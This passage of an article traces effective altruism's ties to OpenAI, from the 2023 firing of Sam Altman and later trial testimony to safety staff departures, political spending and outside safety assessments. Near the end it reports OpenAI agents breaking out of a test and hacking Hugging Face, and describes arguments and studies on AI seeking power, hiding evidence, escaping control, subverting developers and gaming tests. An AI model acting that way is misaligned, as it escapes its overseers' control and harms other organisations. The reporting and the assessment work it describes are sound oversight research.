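The article itself gave reasons to doubt that the firing was a battle between these camps. Altman had called for guardrails while releasing more powerful models, and seemed to sympathise with both sides. The division was also partly commercial. Companies with an early lead and proprietary models tended to support strict rules, while those trying to catch up tended to prefer open-source software and fewer rules. OpenAI belonged with the doomers by that measure, whichever side won in November. No accelerationist sat on its board, and Altman had warned of superhuman AI before OpenAI existed.

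### The directors' reasons

Toner gave her fullest public account in May 2024. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. By her account, the board learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She said he also gave directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes on several occasions and, after her paper appeared, lied to other directors to get her off the board.

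In October 2023, she said, two executives told the directors that they had experienced a toxic atmosphere and "psychological abuse" under Altman. They did not think he was the right person to lead the company to AGI, and they supplied screenshots and other documents. She said Altman could always explain away a single incident, but eventually all four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". The directors told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. Fortune (2024) reported that she rejected the rumour that a technical advance had frightened the board.

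*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical post from 2024, examined these claims. It found little to complain of in the ChatGPT launch, since the underlying model had been available to programmers for months, many employees did not notice the launch either, and nobody had shown that Altman broke a reporting rule. OpenAI said that putting the Startup Fund in Altman's name was the quickest way to set it up, and that he had no financial interest in it. The claim about safety processes could be serious, but Toner had given no details. On the attempt to remove her, newspapers had reported from unnamed sources that Altman told directors McCauley wanted Toner gone, which McCauley called "absolutely false". Only Toner had accused him of this under her own name. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that he admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied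 trying to manipulate the board.

Two years later, the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI filled some of these gaps. In video testimony, Toner said there was "no one single cause" for the firing but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She said one starting point for the decision was when Sutskever confided some concerns of his own. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed he had written the board a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever said he had changed sides afterwards to keep the company from being destroyed, but he did not say he had been wrong about Altman's conduct.

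McCauley's deposition was consistent with Toner's account. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour and said that others in the company were copying his dishonesty. Murati, who had worked under Altman for years and was not on the board, testified that he had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, so they began well before Toner's paper and the quarrel over her seat.

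### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

Altman said in 2024 that he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. He was milder on the witness stand. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he agreed that trust had broken down and spoke of "a big difference of opinion", but called the episode a set of misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board."

Nadella testified that he had asked board members for specifics and got no clear answers. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he called the handling of the firing "amateur city" and said there may have been "jealousies". The New York Times had reported some support for this, writing that Sutskever threatened to quit over the promotion of another researcher, Jakub Pachocki. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and Nadella wanted Altman back, but his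 complaint about specifics is hard to dismiss because the board gave the public none either.

WilmerHale, a law firm that the new board hired in December 2023, provided the nearest thing to an outside judgment. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's statement about candour had accurately described its reasons. It found that the decision followed from a loss of trust, not from worries about unsafe products, the speed of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal.

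WilmerHale's conclusion counts heavily against the EA explanation, but the summary does not address whether the loss of trust was justified. The finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal does not rule out that he misled the board. Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had given few specifics and had not shown the report to employees, the press or the public.

They made this complaint in The Economist in May 2024, where they defended the firing by citing the board's duty to protect the company's public-interest mission. They also warned that the later departure of senior safety staff was a bad sign for OpenAI's ability to govern itself. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that WilmerHale had ruled out concern about the pace of development as a reason for the firing, and that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact. Kachwala's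 *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* presented the exchange as a dispute over whether safety had made the firing necessary.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought Taylor and Summers had answered the wrong charge, rebutting a claim about safety when the old board had complained about candour. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, he noted that they left out the finding they most needed to address, the breakdown in trust. He was right that they left it out, though Toner and McCauley had made that easier by writing about safety staff in an article defending the firing.

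### Safety or candour?

Toner and McCauley, the two directors linked to effective altruism, supplied two of the four votes needed to fire Altman. The vote would have failed without them, so their views matter, but a full explanation also has to account for why Sutskever and D'Angelo voted for the firing.

Sources disagree about whether D'Angelo had ties to effective altruism. Gizmodo wrote that most of the directors did, and The Daily Beast wrote that all the remaining ones did, but neither identified a tie of his. Roberts counted "at least two" EA-linked directors and named Toner and McCauley. In 2023 D'Angelo had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but Altman signed it too, so it cannot explain why D'Angelo voted to fire him. D'Angelo then served on the board that brought Altman back, which would be odd if he had removed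 him on principle for building AI too quickly.

Sutskever's memo, as witnesses and lawyers described it in court, was about lying and management. If the directors had acted mainly from fear of the technology, their documents from 2023 would probably have complained about particular models or release dates, and they would probably have wanted a successor who would slow things down. Their first choice was Murati, who already ran research, product and safety, and whose record on all three the board praised. Shear fits the safety explanation much better, but the directors turned to him only after the talks with Altman had failed and Murati was on her way out.

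If the board fired Altman over his candour, we would expect complaints about matters unrelated to AI risk, from people not known for worrying about it. The Startup Fund and the stories about who wanted Toner removed are two such matters. Murati's testimony is useful because nobody had described her as part of an EA faction.

However, both sides had reasons to prefer this answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Toner and McCauley would have confirmed their critics' story if they had said they fired Altman out of fear of AI, and OpenAI could reassure customers and investors by reporting that safety had played no role. Sutskever's memo is stronger evidence because he wrote it before anyone had a public position to defend. He also confirmed it in court while holding a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion, ABC7 News reported, so he had little to gain from damaging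 its chief executive.

The dispute over Toner's seat suggests another motive: control of the board. If Toner had left, five directors would have remained, and Altman and Brockman would have needed only Sutskever's vote for a majority. That may explain why the directors acted so quickly and secretly. It explains their decision to fire Altman less well, since Toner said they were already seriously discussing it when he tried to remove her.

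The two motives sometimes cannot be separated. One of Toner's charges was that Altman misinformed the board about safety processes, which is a complaint about both honesty and safety. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended at the trial that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits hired by Musk's side, testified that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that Molo could prove these claims, so his opinion is not evidence that they were true.

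The directors' beliefs about AI could also have affected how much dishonesty they would tolerate. McCauley testified that she doubted the board's oversight was meaningful at a time when "the stakes" for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A director who thinks a company may build a catastrophic technology has more reason to fire a chief executive for misreporting a safety check than one who thinks it makes ordinary software. EA ideas may have influenced Toner and McCauley in this way. This is a much narrower claim than Khosla's. If it is right, the directors were doing what OpenAI's founders had set up the board to do.

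### What the verdict decided

The trial ended on May 18, 2026. Musk had accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and his lawyers used the former directors' testimony to attack Altman's honesty. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Because Musk had sued too late, the court did not have to decide whether Altman had lied to his board or why four directors had fired him.

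## The estrangement since 2023 and the ties that remain

When Altman returned in November 2023, the two EA-linked directors left the board, but many people who had joined OpenAI to work on safety stayed. Over the next year, several of the most prominent resigned, and some explained why publicly. Effective altruists and rationalists began to ask whether anyone should still take a job there.

### The departures of 2024

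Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week Ilya Sutskever left. They had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. The team was supposed to benefit from OpenAI's 2023 promise to put a fifth of its computing power into alignment. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reports that Leike had concluded management would not give his team the resources it had promised. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

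Few other departing employees criticised the company, partly because of their exit agreements. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, and those who left risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned, unless they promised never to disparage the company. The agreement could also forbid them to mention that it existed. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher well known on LessWrong, gave up his equity rather than sign.

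Vox exposed the terms in May 2024, and Altman apologised. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He also said that he had not known about the clause but should have, and called it "one of the few times I've been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI". But the clause could work without being enforced, since the threat was enough to make Hilton sign, so the silence of people who left before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

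Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI, including the danger that a few companies would control most of the capability. According to The Mendocino Voice, she testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve the team. Its members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw few chances to do the work she wanted and left. She had watched OpenAI shift from research towards products, and she worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones. In the same account, she also places the end of Superalignment in late 2024, about six months after it actually ended.

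On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell about the enormous computing power that AI development requires, which OpenAI got through deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". That makes sense if OpenAI could fulfil its mission without building AGI itself, but its leaders had decided by 2017 that it could not.

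Some of the people who left had other complaints. Issie Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that Miles Brundage, a longtime policy researcher, left in October 2024 because the limits on what he could publish had "become too much". Tom Cunningham later left the economic research team, worried that it was becoming an advocacy arm of the company. His complaint was unrelated to human extinction, so not every resignation was part of a quarrel with effective altruists.

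### Whether anyone should still work there

In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, argued there and on the Effective Altruism Forum that 80,000 Hours should take OpenAI off its job board. His evidence included the exit agreements and the broken promise of computing power. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, had also lost confidence in OpenAI, but he replied that listing a job did not endorse the employer and that the board was meant to show people where they could work on important problems, including at organisations he disagreed with. By then 80,000 Hours had cut its OpenAI listings to jobs directly in safety or information security.

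Benjamin Ross Hoffman had started much the same dispute in 2017, when he predicted that newcomers would read Open Philanthropy's grant as a recommendation. Barnes's answer works only if job-seekers understand the job board as he did. A safety job also does little good if the safety team cannot get resources, which is why Leike had just resigned.

Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, in September 2026. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the company's own board. Christiano is linked to EA through his earlier work advising Open Philanthropy, so his appointment restored, in a weaker form, the board-level tie to EA that OpenAI lost in the 2023 crisis.

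Christiano (2026) gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, though he described the numbers as rough statements of belief. He argued that AI may soon do AI research by itself. Each advance would then produce more and better automated researchers, which would make further advances, and superintelligence might follow within months. He also argued that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide the evidence. He thought recent incidents showed that this danger was more than theoretical. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable.

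Christiano joined anyway because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". Open Philanthropy made nearly the same case for its 2017 grant, but it relied on private influence that outsiders could never confirm. Christiano wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

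Other effective altruists have drawn the opposite lesson from the same history. Some ask on the effective altruism forum why the movement put so much money and talent into a company led by a man they consider dishonest.

### "Doomers" and "pragmatic centrists"

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2023 that Altman had called effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement". His criticism was broader in 2026. At a G20 summit in North Carolina, shortly before OpenAI released its model Astra, he called the company "pragmatic centrists" who wanted to avoid both "blind optimism" and "doomerism". In that appearance and an interview the same day, both recounted in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, he also said that the next models would be "sobering for everybody" and that progress on alignment and safety would probably set OpenAI's pace from then on.

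Chris Lehane, who advised Altman during the November 2023 crisis and has led OpenAI's policy work since August 2024, has insisted that rogue effective altruists orchestrated Altman's firing. In April 2026 he told the San Francisco Standard that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He described one extreme as people who expected everyone to live by the beach and paint watercolours, and the other as "the doomers", who had "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity".

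Angelo (2026) reports in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’* that a man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home the week before, and that the authorities found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would wipe out humanity. Lehane had good reason to ask people to choose their words carefully, but "doomer" is a loose label that would also fit Altman in 2015.

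OpenAI's critics in and around the two communities mostly object to its incentives. Toner and McCauley wrote in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They thought that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI. Their argument does not depend on Altman's character and would apply to Anthropic too.

### Subpoenas and campaign money

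The estrangement became a political and legal fight over regulation and OpenAI's plan to restructure. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Some of its staff signed an open letter supporting the bill, and Jason Kwon, the chief of strategy, told employees they were free to sign. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Lehane is often blamed for OpenAI's combative approach, but the company says it opposed the bill before he took charge of policy.

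In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Encode, a small AI safety nonprofit, filed a brief against the plan in Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI responded in 2025 by subpoenaing the leaders of Encode and several other nonprofits that opposed the restructuring. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena for Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, to his home. OpenAI demanded documents about his communications with Musk, including any about SB 53, a later California safety bill that Encode supported.

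Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate supporters of a bill that would bind it, and denied that Musk funded Encode. Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation". OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk's money, because Encode had received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had funded in the past. Lapowsky discloses that the institute has also funded the publisher of Transformer, where her article appeared. The questions about SB 53 are harder to justify, since the lawsuit was about OpenAI's structure, not state safety rules. OpenAI says its lawyers, not Lehane, decided what to ask for.

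Campaign spending came from people at OpenAI rather than from the company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political action committee that launched in August 2025 with $100 million. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. Lehane helped shape it, modelling it on a committee he had set up for the cryptocurrency industry, and reportedly still advises it informally. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored an AI safety bill called the RAISE Act. Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. OpenAI stresses that this was a personal donation. The distinction between personal and company activity is less clear for Leading the Future, because Lehane runs OpenAI's policy work.

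On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million of company money in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Neither contest was strictly between effective altruists and their opponents, since people support or oppose AI regulation for many reasons, but the donations put the presidents and company funds of two laboratories with a shared origin on opposing sides.

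### The 2023 division in September 2026

By September 2026, the people warning about AI no longer fit the split between doomers and accelerationists that the press had described in 2023. OpenAI's own agents had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In a mid-September interview, Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who had joined OpenAI, published a memo predicting AI agents that no human would own and nobody could simply unplug, the sort of thing Yudkowsky's circle had been warning about for two decades.

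The Trump administration, meanwhile, blamed effective altruism. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported mid-month that senior officials had begun targeting the movement. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called EA's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Trump rejected the idea of an international slowdown.

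Nolan and Forlini explain the attacks as a way to discredit wider worries about AI before they turn into law. The administration feared losing ground to China and upsetting a stock market that AI shares had lifted. If the attacks were meant to discredit those worries, they had not worked by late September, when a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A fear once associated with a small movement had become common, and OpenAI's chief executive, whom that movement had supposedly tried to depose, was voicing it too.

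Altman still disagreed with the movement about what to do. In October he told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Benefits Warrant Accepting Some Risks* (2026) also quotes him as seeing "a lot of daylight" between OpenAI and Anthropic on regulation. His position is close to the one he took at OpenAI's launch, and Scott Alexander's objection to it still applies. Accepting some bad things is sensible when society can recover from them, but it could not recover from the risk Christiano described.

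### Researchers, assessors and grants

OpenAI still depends on safety researchers who move between the company and outside groups. That arrangement came under strain in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three of them, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three denied it in an open letter and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work as they had before (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). They had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

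According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied firing the researchers for raising safety concerns. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can have a legitimate rule about confidential material and still frighten people by enforcing it against those who investigate its failures.

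After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI turned to two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes that grant as paying for the investigation's groundwork. This is the clearest current case of EA-linked money supporting scrutiny of OpenAI.

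On November 16, 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four more groups whose staff would examine its models and safeguards from the inside:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It will choose its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to.
- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
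- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game the tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

METR and Apollo have roots in the EA world. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, who used to work at Open Philanthropy, helped lead a recent METR study of whether AI systems could escape control inside AI companies, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. OpenAI and three other developers assisted with the study. Apollo started in 2023 under the legal umbrella of Rethink Priorities, an EA research organisation, with early support from Open Philanthropy. Goodfire,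 by contrast, is a company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion.

An assessor's terms of access matter more than its EA links, which do not guarantee that it will be either tough on OpenAI or friendly to it. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how any removal limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain as essential to the agreement.

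The rationalist writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these agreements fell well short of Altman's September 12 pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. He hoped the pilot would be a step towards that access and feared that it was a retreat. On December 4, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so far that Apollo could not establish whether models can act against their users. That supports Mowshowitz's fear, although the work has months to run.

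In 2026, nine years after Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants of its own for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Effective altruists have funded work on the first three for years. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team had thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that he and his colleagues now saw this as one part of the problem. He did not name the recipients, so it is too early to say how much of the money will reach EA-linked groups.

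The Foundation has also hired from Coefficient Giving, the movement's main funder. Jacob Trefethen, who oversaw more than $500 million in grants there, leads the Foundation's work on life sciences and disease, according to Almeida (2026). Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the resilience programme. OpenAI has given £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic and several AI safety funds have also donated to the project.

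### The attachment to Anthropic

Critics now associate effective altruism more with Anthropic than with OpenAI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic, which had resisted some military uses of its models, of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military. Anthropic does have ties to effective altruism through its early investors and the past work of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for Open Philanthropy.

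Amodei now denies any link to the movement, as eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes. He can speak for his own beliefs, but the ties are documented. A better reply is that effective altruists work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that people worried about AI would naturally favour whichever lab they think takes the danger most seriously.

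The financial side of the criticism is harder to answer. In September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, predicted that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how much those companies were worth. Anthropic went public in November. A safety group that depends on donations from Anthropic shareholders may still criticise the company, but it would have more to lose by doing so than Open Philanthropy ever had with OpenAI, because Open Philanthropy was OpenAI's donor.
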